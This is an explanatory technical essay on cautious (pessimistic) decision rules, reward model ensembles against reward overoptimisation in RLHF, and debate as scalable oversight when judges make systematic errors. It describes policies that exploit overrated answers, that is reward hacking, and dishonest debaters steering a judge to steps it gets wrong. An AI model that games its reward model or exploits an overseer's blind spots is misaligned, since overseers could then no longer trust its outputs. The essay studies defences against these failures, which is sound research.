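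The middle part can't be positive, because the chosen option has the highest cautious score. The last part can't be positive either if every cautious score is below the true value. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the best option's cautious score falls below its true value. If every true value lies within its margin of the estimate, this amount is at most twice the best option's margin, however wide the other margins are.

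The same argument works for any other good option. If A's margin is 0.1, the option chosen by the pessimistic rule will be worth at most 0.2 less than A.

### How the most likely reward model can fail

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied this reasoning to reward models. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an output, and that people's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. The developer fits the weights by maximum likelihood, which gives the best-fit reward model. With probability at least 1 − δ, after n comparisons,

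error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C does not depend on n. The best-fit model therefore converges to the truth. However, "error" here is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference across the pairs that people compared. A pair that appears once among a million comparisons barely affects it, so the model can be badly wrong about that pair while its measured error is tiny.

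Zhu and colleagues prove that this can make the greedy choice fail even with four possible outputs. Their two features are abstract, but for illustration we can treat one as an unsupported claim, which lowers an answer's reward by 1, and the other as a worked example, which raises it by 0.1.

| | Unsupported claim | Worked example | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| Answer 2 | Yes | No | −1 |
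| Answer 3 | No | No | 0 |
| Answer 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons in the dataset, all but one are between answers 1 and 2, and the remaining one is between answers 2 and 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the judge prefers answer 2 to answer 3. If this happens, the best-fit model gives unsupported claims a positive weight, because only this comparison provides evidence about them. The greedy rule then chooses answer 1 or 2 and loses at least 1.

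Comparing answers 1 and 2 another million times leaves that 27% unchanged. With a large dataset the greedy rule's average loss is therefore about 0.27, although the theorem's lower bound is only 0.1.

The pessimistic version keeps every set of weights within the error bound. It scores each answer by its lowest reward relative to a reference answer under any of those sets. If answer 3 is the reference, answers 1 and 2 get low scores because the weight on unsupported claims could be almost anything. Answer 4 differs from answer 3 only by the worked example, and the many comparisons of answers 1 and 2 have measured the effect of including one. The rule therefore chooses answer 4 once the error bound is small enough, even though nobody compared answer 4 with anything. Until then it chooses answer 3, which loses only 0.1.

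More generally, Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule's loss is at most

C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × coverage coefficient.

The coefficient is low when the value of the best policy's outputs relative to the reference can be estimated precisely from the data. For a fixed coefficient, the loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). No method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor on every problem with equally good coverage.

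Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a pessimistic score has to be relative to a reference, and the choice of reference matters. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the feature values that appear most often in the data. In their counterexample, these belong to answer 2, which is part of every comparison. Answer 1 is almost certainly slightly better than answer 2, while answers 3 and 4 could be much worse. The pessimistic rule then chooses answer 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 every time, almost four times the greedy rule's average loss.

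This doesn't contradict the theorem, because changing the reference makes the coverage coefficient grow with √n. Maximin had the same weakness in inverse reward design, where the sampled reward functions needed a common zero point. A developer who wants protection should use a reference answer known to be acceptable, however rarely it appears in the data.

The protection also depends on the reward being a weighted sum of features. If a worked example helps only when there is a claim for it to support, comparisons of answers 1 and 2 are no evidence about answer 4. For rewards that aren't weighted sums, Zhu and colleagues' error bound includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data. Their method also can't be applied directly to a neural network, so developers need substitutes, such as disagreement among several reward models.

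### Why every rule has a similar worst case

If the rare feature in the counterexample is instead a useful citation that raises the reward by 1, and everything else stays the same, answer 1 becomes the best, with a reward of 1.1. The greedy rule misses it only when the single comparison comes out wrong, so its average loss is still about 0.27. The pessimistic rule, with answer 3 as its reference, avoids the unfamiliar feature and loses at least 1 every time. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee does not help here because the data do not cover the best answer.

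Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, considered all such problems together. They gave each of k options a fixed number of trials, with average rewards between 0 and 1, and studied the rules that score options by average + a/√n. They proved that the largest expected regret of any rule whatsoever is at least a constant times

1 ÷ √(number of trials of the least-sampled option).

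Every rule in the family matches this up to a logarithmic factor, as long as a is not too large in either direction. Optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules are therefore all close to minimax optimal. (The guarantee has a loose constant. With two options, it says nothing useful until each has had about 200 trials.)

This is because the worst case can always involve the least-sampled option, which may be the best one if a rule tends to avoid it, or a bad one if the rule tends to choose it. More trials of the other options can't prevent either outcome. Zhu and colleagues' result is compatible with this because they consider only problems where the data cover the best policy well, which excludes cases where avoiding unfamiliar options is a mistake.

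The rules do differ on particular problems. Xiao and colleagues derived a separate upper bound on regret for each:

| Rule | When its bound is small |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Some good option has plenty of data |
| Greedy | Some good option and every option worse than it have plenty of data |
| Optimistic | Every option worse than some good option has plenty of data |

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) draws a similar contrast for reward learning. It bounds the greedy policy's regret by the largest estimation error over a set of candidate actions, while the pessimistic policy's regret depends on how well the data cover the best policy.

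The pessimistic condition is usually the easiest to meet when there are many options. Suppose that m of the k options, picked at random, have unlimited data and the others have one observation each. Xiao and colleagues prove that the pessimistic bound is lower than the optimistic one with probability at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

The optimistic bound does better only if the m well-sampled options are exactly the m worst. With two options and one well sampled, this is true in one of the two possible cases. With ten options and five well sampled, it is true in one of 252.

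These figures compare upper bounds, but simulations of actual regret showed the same pattern. With two options, pessimism and optimism each had lower regret on half of the problems. As the number of options grew, pessimism had lower regret on nearly all problems. This is good evidence that pessimism does better more often, but it doesn't show which rule has less regret overall, because pessimism's rare losses could be much larger than its usual gains. The result also assumes that the well-sampled options are random. If people mostly recorded failures, the data would mostly cover bad options, which favours optimism.

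Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can be close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there are problems where its regret is higher, by an arbitrarily large factor, than that of some other nearly minimax-optimal rule. With two options, for example, a rule that leans slightly towards the first will hardly ever go wrong when the first is better, so a neutral rule does much worse than it on those problems. A rule that leans towards the second has the same advantage when the second is better.

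One proposed justification for pessimism divides the regret on each problem by a measure of the problem's difficulty. Difficulty is the average error a good estimator would make about the best option's value if we already knew which option was best. For results with a standard deviation of 1, it is roughly 0.5 if that option has had 4 trials and 0.01 if it has had 10,000. The pessimistic rule's regret is never more than a slowly growing multiple of the difficulty, while the multiple can be far larger for greedy and optimistic rules.

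This is a precise description of what pessimism achieves more than a reason to be pessimistic. Under the measure, a large loss counts for little when the best option has little data, and pessimism does badly on those problems. A developer who mainly wants to do at least about as well as the best thoroughly tested option should accept the measure. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee also holds with any well-covered policy in place of the best one. But a developer looking for a rare breakthrough has no reason to discount the loss from missing it.

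### Staying close to behaviour that the data cover

Another kind of pessimism penalises a policy for departing from the behaviour that produced the data, without estimating the uncertainty of each option. Buckman and colleagues describe this as imitation with minor deviations. The penalty remains even when an unusual option has been tried thousands of times, so even unlimited data may not lead to the best policy.

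RLHF already includes a penalty for drifting from the language model's starting behaviour, and Zhu and colleagues see their theory as a rationale for it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that with this penalty, a developer can use the best-fit reward estimates as they are and match the guarantees that earlier work obtained with pessimistic ones. The optimal policy then has the form

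new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(η × reward),

where the reward lies between 0 and 1 and a larger η means a weaker penalty. No answer can become more than exp(η) times as likely as it was at the start. If the starting model gives an answer with probability one in a million, the trained model gives it with probability at most about 7 in a million when η is 2, however badly the reward model overrates it. When η is 10, the limit is about 2%, which is much less reassuring.

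The greedy rule in Zhu and colleagues' counterexample has no such limit and can put all its probability on one overrated answer. The two theorems also measure success differently. Wu and colleagues include the penalty in the goal, so a policy can be nearly optimal by their measure and still earn much less reward than the best answer would. Their optimal policy also gives some probability to every answer the starting model might give. Covering this policy well therefore requires data on the starting model's whole range of answers, which is more demanding than covering a single best answer.

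### When the greedy rule is best on average

Worst-case results don't account for how common each problem is. In *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) point out that the choice between greedy and pessimistic rules depends on how one measures performance. They average regret over problems drawn from a known prior, and say the greedy rule suits this measure better.

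Aouali (2026) proves in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* that no rule does better by this measure than the greedy rule, which chooses the option with the highest posterior mean. An option's posterior mean is its expected true value given the data, so no other choice has a higher expected value on any dataset, and therefore no other rule does better on average. In Aouali's simulations, with problems drawn from the prior, the greedy policy did better on average than the pessimistic one.

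"Greedy" has a different meaning here from before, because a posterior mean is not a raw average. Suppose the prior is equivalent to m imaginary trials of each option, with an average result of 0.5. The posterior mean is then

(0.5 × m + average × n) ÷ (m + n).

| Prior worth | Posterior mean of A | Posterior mean of B | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 trials | 0.600 | 0.800 | B |
| 4 trials | 0.596 | 0.650 | B |
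| 20 trials | 0.583 | 0.550 | A |

Once the prior is worth more than about 9 trials, the greedy rule switches from B to A, the well-tested option, without any separate penalty for uncertainty. A correct prior removes the optimizer's curse because it already accounts for how often a mediocre option does well by luck. In the example with 20 options that each succeed half the time, somebody who knew how such options usually perform would heavily discount four successes out of four.

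A further penalty for uncertainty can make large regrets harder to avoid. In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) look for the choice with the lowest limit that regret will stay below with high probability, such as 95%. They prove that penalising uncertainty can raise this limit even in very simple problems, because an uncertain option may turn out to be very good, and a person who avoided it would then regret doing so.

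Suppose A's value has a posterior mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while B's has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.25, both normally distributed and independent. A pessimist who scores each option by its 5th percentile gives A 0.52 and B 0.24, and picks A. But A has a 5% chance of falling short of B by more than 0.47, while B has a 5% chance of falling short of A by more than 0.37. Petrik and colleagues found that randomising between options often reduces this shortfall, called regret, further.

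All of this depends on the prior. If a developer wrongly believes that options average 0.9, and gives this belief the weight of 20 trials, A's posterior mean is 0.65 and an untried option's is 0.9. The greedy rule picks the untried option, while a pessimistic rule based on trial counts would not. Aouali tested wrong priors in simulation and found that performance fell as the errors grew, though the method still did better than a simpler Bayesian one. That test did not compare greedy and pessimistic choices, and Aouali leaves guarantees under a wrong prior as an open question.

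### When caution is worth buying

The value of caution in the four-answer problem depends on the prior probability of each of its two versions. Let q be the prior probability that the unfamiliar feature is harmful, like the unsupported claim, rather than as helpful as the citation. Answers 1 and 2 have been compared many times, but only one comparison gives evidence about the unfamiliar feature. Following that comparison loses 0.27 on average, whether the feature is harmful or helpful. Always avoiding the feature loses nothing if it is harmful and 1 if it is helpful, for an average loss of 1 − q. Avoiding it is therefore better when q is above 73%.

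A Bayesian who knows q gets this right without a separate rule. When q is above 73%, one favourable comparison isn't enough to change the Bayesian's mind, and they avoid the feature, as a pessimist would. Between 27% and 73%, they follow the comparison, and below 27% they include the feature regardless of the comparison. Uncertainty about the feature therefore justifies avoiding it only if there is also reason to think that unfamiliar features are mostly harmful. Buckman and colleagues argue this about policies in general.

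Unequal stakes change the threshold. If including a harmful feature would lose 10 while missing a helpful one would still lose 1, and the comparison were just as unreliable, avoiding the feature would be better whenever q was above 21%. Pessimism is easiest to justify when nobody can estimate q well, one kind of mistake would clearly be much worse than the other, and there is an acceptable, well-tested fallback. If the fallback is poor, as it was for the agent that had only ever flattered, pessimism can preserve bad behaviour.

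Collecting more data on the neglected feature can help more than either rule. Zhu and colleagues note that their error bound also shows which pairs to compare next, which are those whose difference the existing data cover worst. If the developer in the four-answer problem compared answers 2 and 3 in 25 independent comparisons instead of one, the chance that most of them would favor the worse answer would fall from 27% to 0.7%. The greedy rule's average loss would fall to about 0.007, whether the feature was harmful or helpful.

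## Cautious reward models in training from human feedback

When the reward model is a neural network, the usual substitute for Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic rule is an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models whose disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. Ensembles help against errors that differ from model to model, but not against errors that all the models share. Caution can also have major drawbacks when a single reward model would have been good enough.

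### Where overoptimisation enters

Once developers have fitted a reward model to people's comparisons, they train the language model to maximise

average reward − b × KL divergence from the starting model.

The divergence is averaged over the trained model's answers, and b is the weight of the penalty. Developers can avoid the computation of further training by using best-of-n instead. They leave the language model unchanged, generate n answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest reward. This also moves the distribution of answers away from the starting model's, by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

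Both methods search for answers with high scores, which include answers that the reward model overrates, so the optimizer's curse applies here too. Training makes it worse because the answers drift away from the kind that people compared. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured the effect by checking each answer for "unsupported" tokens, which are words or parts of words that practically never follow the preceding text in the reward model's training data. The reward model picked the better of two answers 75.9% of the time when the answers had no such tokens, but only 58.1% of the time when they did, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of answers with unsupported tokens grew as training went on.

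The damage is easy to see when a computer can check the answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used best-of-n on school mathematics problems. As they raised n, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers per problem. Generating more answers raised the chance of getting a correct one, but also the chance of getting a wrong one that the reward model scored highly.

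### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of several reward models into one:

- The mean rule uses the average score.
- The minimum rule uses the lowest score.
- The variance rule uses the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement.

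Suppose five reward models each score a good answer 1, and they score a bad answer 10, −1, −1, −1 and −1. The bad answer wins under the mean rule, 1.2 to 1, because of one large overestimate. It loses under the minimum rule, −1 to 1. The variance of its scores is 19.4, so it also loses under the variance rule with λ = 0.1, −0.7 to 1. The minimum rule prevents an answer from being overrated as long as at least one model does not overrate it.

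The scores also need a common zero point, as the sampled reward functions did in inverse reward design, but comparisons alone don't supply one. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each compared pair towards zero.

### One formula for all three rules

Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules are versions of a single formula. They treat the reward R of an answer as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score the same probability. An imaginary adversary can replace p with another distribution Q to make the reward look worse, but has to pay b times the KL divergence of Q from p. The cautious score r is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

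r = min over Q of [average of R under Q + b × KL(Q from p)].

To solve this, let C = E[exp(−R/b)], where E is the average under p, and let Q* be the distribution p(R) × exp(−R/b) ÷ C, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the KL divergence of Q from Q* shows that for any Q, the total in brackets equals

b × KL(Q from Q*) − b log C.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best with Q = Q*, which leaves

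r = −b log E[exp(−R/b)].

When b is large, changing the distribution is so expensive that Q stays close to p, and r approaches the mean. When b is small, the adversary can put almost all the probability on the lowest score, and r approaches the minimum. Expanding the formula in powers of 1/b gives

r = mean − variance ÷ (2b) + third central moment ÷ (6b²) − …

The first two terms are the variance rule with λ = 1/(2b). The rule is exact if the rewards are normally distributed, because the later terms are then zero.

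Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2, and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| b | Adversary's probability for the two low scores | Formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | −1.84 | −11.6 |

When b is below 0.4, the variance rule is more pessimistic than the worst case, giving a score below that of any of the ten models. At b = 0.1, its score is far below all of them. At b = 1, the rule is too lenient because it ignores the third term, which is negative here since the dissenting models' scores are far below the rest.

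Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is already about 71%, and estimates of the later terms are even less reliable.

The formula also doesn't determine how cautious to be. Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic version, b log E[exp(R/b)], by assuming that a higher reward makes an answer exponentially more likely to count as optimal. For the ten models at b = 1, it gives 1.78 instead of −0.46. Whether uncertainty raises or lowers the score therefore depends on the derivation, and caution has to come from a belief that overrating an answer does more harm than underrating it.

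Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty in training as the adversary's b, although they note that the two have different roles and need not be equal. The suggestion doesn't match what has worked so far. With the variance rule, Coste and colleagues got their best reinforcement learning results with a KL weight of 0.01. The suggestion would then make λ equal to 50, but they used a λ of 0.1 in some of those experiments and 0.5 for best-of-n.

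### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues avoided the expense of human judges by treating a "gold" reward model as the truth, a method that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had introduced. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and Coste and colleagues fitted smaller reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, to its choices. In half of the experiments they flipped 25% of the choices at random, because human judges disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data and differing only in their random seeds. Coste and colleagues used the ensembles to train a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and to select its answers by best-of-n, with n up to 12,500.

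| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | Overoptimised | Needed a KL weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably |
| Mean | Overoptimised only with flipped choices | Did best with a KL weight of 0.01, or 0.1 with flipped choices |
| Minimum and variance rule | No overoptimisation | Overoptimised without a KL penalty, but not with a weight of 0.01 |

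In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter models, all three rules produced final gold scores about 30% higher than a single reward model did, and up to about 75% higher when some choices were flipped. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so their direction is more informative than their size. In reinforcement learning with flipped choices, the variance among the members grew about 2.5 times during training under the mean rule, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. The language model trained on the mean moved towards answers that only some of the members overrated. Four or five members gave most of the benefit.

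However, the experiment mostly tested the kind of error that ensembles are good at correcting. Randomly flipped labels don't favour any particular sort of answer, and ensemble members trained from different seeds fit them differently. Human judges have consistent tastes, which the members are more likely to learn in the same way.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks (summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies) and human labels of factual consistency for the third. To vary how much the reward models had in common, they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seeds for pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from general text. They then fine-tuned each one into five reward models for each task, which gave 25 per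 task and size.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to their training data. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful replies. This is a practical case of the problem with best-fit models, because the comparisons can't distinguish between reward models that lead to different behaviour once developers optimise against them.

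Ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members shared it. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same answers, and the difference between the two kinds of ensemble remained with larger models. Coste and colleagues used only ensembles with shared pretraining, which give less protection.

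### Errors that every member shares

If all ten reward models give a bad answer a score of 2, there is no disagreement to penalise, so the formula gives 2 no matter how much pessimism b adds.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused a few stock formats. In one example, every reward model in the ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. These errors are systematic, and their most likely source is the data. If accurate summaries in the training examples tend to be short, every member can learn that short summaries are good, whatever its random seed. Adding more members would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

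Pretraining the members of an ensemble differently helps because they then represent text differently, but it takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that need less compute because their members share more of the network.

Some reward model ensembles use one network with several final layers, and others add a separate small set of trainable weights for each member, which seems to work better. Members that share more of the network probably share more errors. Another method averages the members' parameters into a single model. That model takes little compute to run, but averaging removes the disagreement that a cautious rule depends on.

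### When the minimum does worse than the mean

Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the minimum rule and found it worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. To see how this can happen, suppose a good answer is worth 1 and a poor one 0, and each of five reward models adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The mean ranks the good answer first 94% of the time, but the minimum only about 86%, because it uses just one of the five scores.

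The minimum is better than the mean when errors are rare and large, as with the bad answer that one model scored at 10, but the mean is better when errors are frequent, moderate and independent, because they then average out. Hahami and colleagues expect the minimum to do badly when an ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated. It then adds little protection, because the lowest score is often too high as well, and it still discards most of the scores.

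### The caution that a KL penalty already supplies

RLHF may not need cautious reward models, because the KL penalty already keeps the language model close to familiar behaviour. Wu and colleagues' theorem supports this by showing that best-fit reward estimates can be enough when the objective includes the penalty. Hahami and colleagues' formula also approaches the mean when b is large.

But a KL penalty restrains good and bad changes alike. Eight models score the disputed answer at 2 and two score it at −2, while all ten score another, undisputed answer at 2. With b = 1 and the mean rule, training multiplies the probability of the disputed answer by 3.3 and that of the undisputed one by 7.4, relative to an answer with a score of 0. With the cautious formula, the factors are 0.63 and 7.4. To limit the disputed answer to a 10% increase with the KL penalty alone, a developer would need a b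 of about 12.6, and the undisputed answer would then gain only 17%.

Several groups have objected to relying on the KL penalty. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that it reduces overoptimisation but restricts improvement too much. Coste and colleagues' experiments give direct evidence of this restriction, since a single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty measures distance from the starting model, whereas the reward model may have learned from another model's answers.

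Dai and colleagues try to mark out the region where the reward model is reliable. Their method, BSPO, gives the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the value of supported tokens unchanged. In their tests, the gold score kept rising at KL divergences where training with an ordinary penalty had already begun to overoptimise. The boundary is still rough, because a bad answer can consist entirely of supported tokens.

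Cautious methods still need the KL penalty. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found that the gold score collapsed at a KL weight of 0.001 both in ordinary training and with their own cautious method. At 0.005 and 0.01, the cautious method did better.

### Pessimism in best-of-n

Yu and colleagues get a measure of uncertainty from a single reward model. They train a small second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. It makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they score each answer by

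reward − λ × prediction error.

They trained the second network only on answers to school mathematics problems, then tested it on those problems, on harder mathematics and on a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when choosing from 512:

| Selection by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
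| Penalty only | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

Adding the penalty to the reward helped on all three sets. The combination also had a higher peak accuracy than the reward alone, so there was no loss on average. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked even better. Where the reward model was useful, ignoring it lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.8 percentage points at 512 answers and 1.3 at the peak.

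These averages don't show how often the penalty rejected a correct answer that the reward model would have chosen. The risk of such rejections is greatest when the right answer is unusual, as a solution to a hard problem may be. Part of the gain may come from catching formatting errors. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required final line. A penalty on unusual answers may help less with open-ended questions that have no required format.

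A second network that fitted better was slightly worse at this job. The larger versions had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones on ordinary answers, but final accuracy was 78% to 80% with the larger versions and 81% to 82% with the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks also reproducing the representations of unusual answers, which made their errors a weaker sign that an answer was unusual.

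### Ensembles without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting model. It can still overoptimise, because the change in an answer's probability acts as an implicit reward estimate.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the comparisons into separate parts and train one language model on each. They then give each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability any of the models gives it, after a correction that puts the models on a common scale. Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and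 0.5. Ignoring the correction, the minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 when scaled to sum to 1. The second answer is now the most probable, although neither model ranked it first.

In experiments, the quality of ordinary DPO's answers rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while the quality of the ensemble's answers rose and stayed high. At its best, the ensemble beat its starting model in 76.1% of comparisons for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model. The better of two other cautious methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%, respectively.

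The main drawback is that each member is trained on only part of the comparisons, and for two of the models, using more than two members made the results worse. Using less data for each member would bring no benefit where ordinary DPO had not yet begun to overoptimise. Generating answers also takes longer, and developers can't easily train the result further because it is a combination of models.

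Barla and colleagues prove that their method does well whenever the data cover a good policy, but the proof requires more ensemble members than the experiments used. Even with one prompt, ten possible answers and 95% confidence, it requires 27 members, whereas two or three worked best in practice. The good results therefore support the method, but not the theorem's explanation of why it works.

### The direction of each update

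Ono and colleagues focus on whether training makes good answers more likely and bad answers less likely. In the training method they use, the language model gives several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the average score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An advantage with the wrong sign does the most harm, because training then reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one.

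They calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change before the sign flips:

Δ = |advantage| ÷ distance between the answer's internal representation and the group's average.

The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the amount of caution. Suppose ε is 0.2 and Δ equals the advantage. An advantage of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3, while an advantage of 0.1 becomes −0.1, so training makes that answer less likely instead of more likely. In the setting with the largest gain, the method reversed the direction of training for 40% of the answers in each batch.

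The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a gold model rated the trained model's answer higher than a reference answer. Ordinary training includes a KL penalty, and the ensemble uses the variance rule.

| Task and language model | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble | BSPO | Sign method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
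| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

Caution hurt performance most clearly in the fourth row, where ordinary training worked very well. The ensemble scored 8 points lower than ordinary training, and BSPO scored 27 lower. On the instruction tasks, ordinary training made the language model worse than it had been at the start. The ensemble prevented most or all of that damage but barely improved the model beyond its starting point. The sign method gained 39 points in the first row and lost about 1 in the second, a loss within the variation between runs. Its advantage also shrank when Ono and colleagues trained the reward model on more comparisons.

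The comparison somewhat disadvantages the ensemble, because its three reward models were made smaller so that their total size matched the single model's. The ensemble still did poorly in the first row when its members were larger. Several of the figures for the ensemble and BSPO also come from a single run, and the researchers who produced them were testing a competing method.

Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method, including their own, that the gold model scored highest. A developer using human feedback has no gold model, and the right amount of caution depends on how unreliable the reward model has become. The nearest substitute is to have people rate a sample of the trained model's answers during training, and to increase the caution or stop when their ratings no longer rise with the reward model's score.

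## What a debate assumes about its judge

Asking people to rate a sample of answers helps only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. Debate is meant for answers that are too long or difficult for a person to check in full. Two AI systems argue until their disagreement narrows to a small point, and the judge only has to decide who is right about that point. The result can then depend on a single judgement, so the designer needs a model of the judge's mistakes, including whether they repeat, which can matter more than how common they are.

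### How a debate checks a long argument

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on a library (ready-made code from elsewhere). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version, so the judge now only has to check the version number.

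Suppose one debater, Alice, presents an argument with 1,024 steps, and her opponent, Bob, says it contains a mistake. Alice claims that each half is correct, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this with the half he picked. After ten rounds, a single step is left, so the judge checks one step instead of 1,024. If the argument contains a mistake, Bob can narrow the dispute to the step where it occurs, and if it doesn't, every step he could end on is correct. A judge who is never wrong about a single step therefore always picks the honest debater.

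A judge who is occasionally wrong about single steps may decide debates wrongly far more often. Suppose Alice presents an argument, Bob challenges it, and the judge would wrongly reject one correct step in 1,000, always the same ones. A correct argument with 1,024 steps has a 64% chance of containing at least one of them. If Bob is dishonest and knows which steps they are, he can lead the debate to one and win. A dishonest Alice can similarly build her argument around a false step that the judge would accept.

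### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

The simplest assumption is that the judge makes no mistakes about questions this small. A more realistic one is that mistakes are random, in which case asking more people solves the problem. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 21 people is wrong only when at least 11 of them are:

P(majority wrong) = sum over k from 11 to 21 of C(21, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.4 in a million,

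where C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 21.

Asking more judges and taking the majority answer doesn't correct a misconception they all share. If every judge is wrong about the same 10% of questions, so is the majority, and debaters who know this can choose those questions.

| The judges' mistakes | One answer wrong | Majority of 21 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Independent each time | 10% | 0.00014% |
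| The same 10% of questions | 10% | 10% |
| The same 10%, and debaters choose the question | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |

A designer who knew which questions people get wrong could avoid them. The difficult case is a judge with systematic errors in unknown places.

### Letting the opponent overturn some answers

For this case, Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a change to the rules of debate. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. The debate then works as follows:

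- Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false.
- Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions. It may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
- The debate consults the human judge as usual, but whenever it reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Irving states that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of questions.

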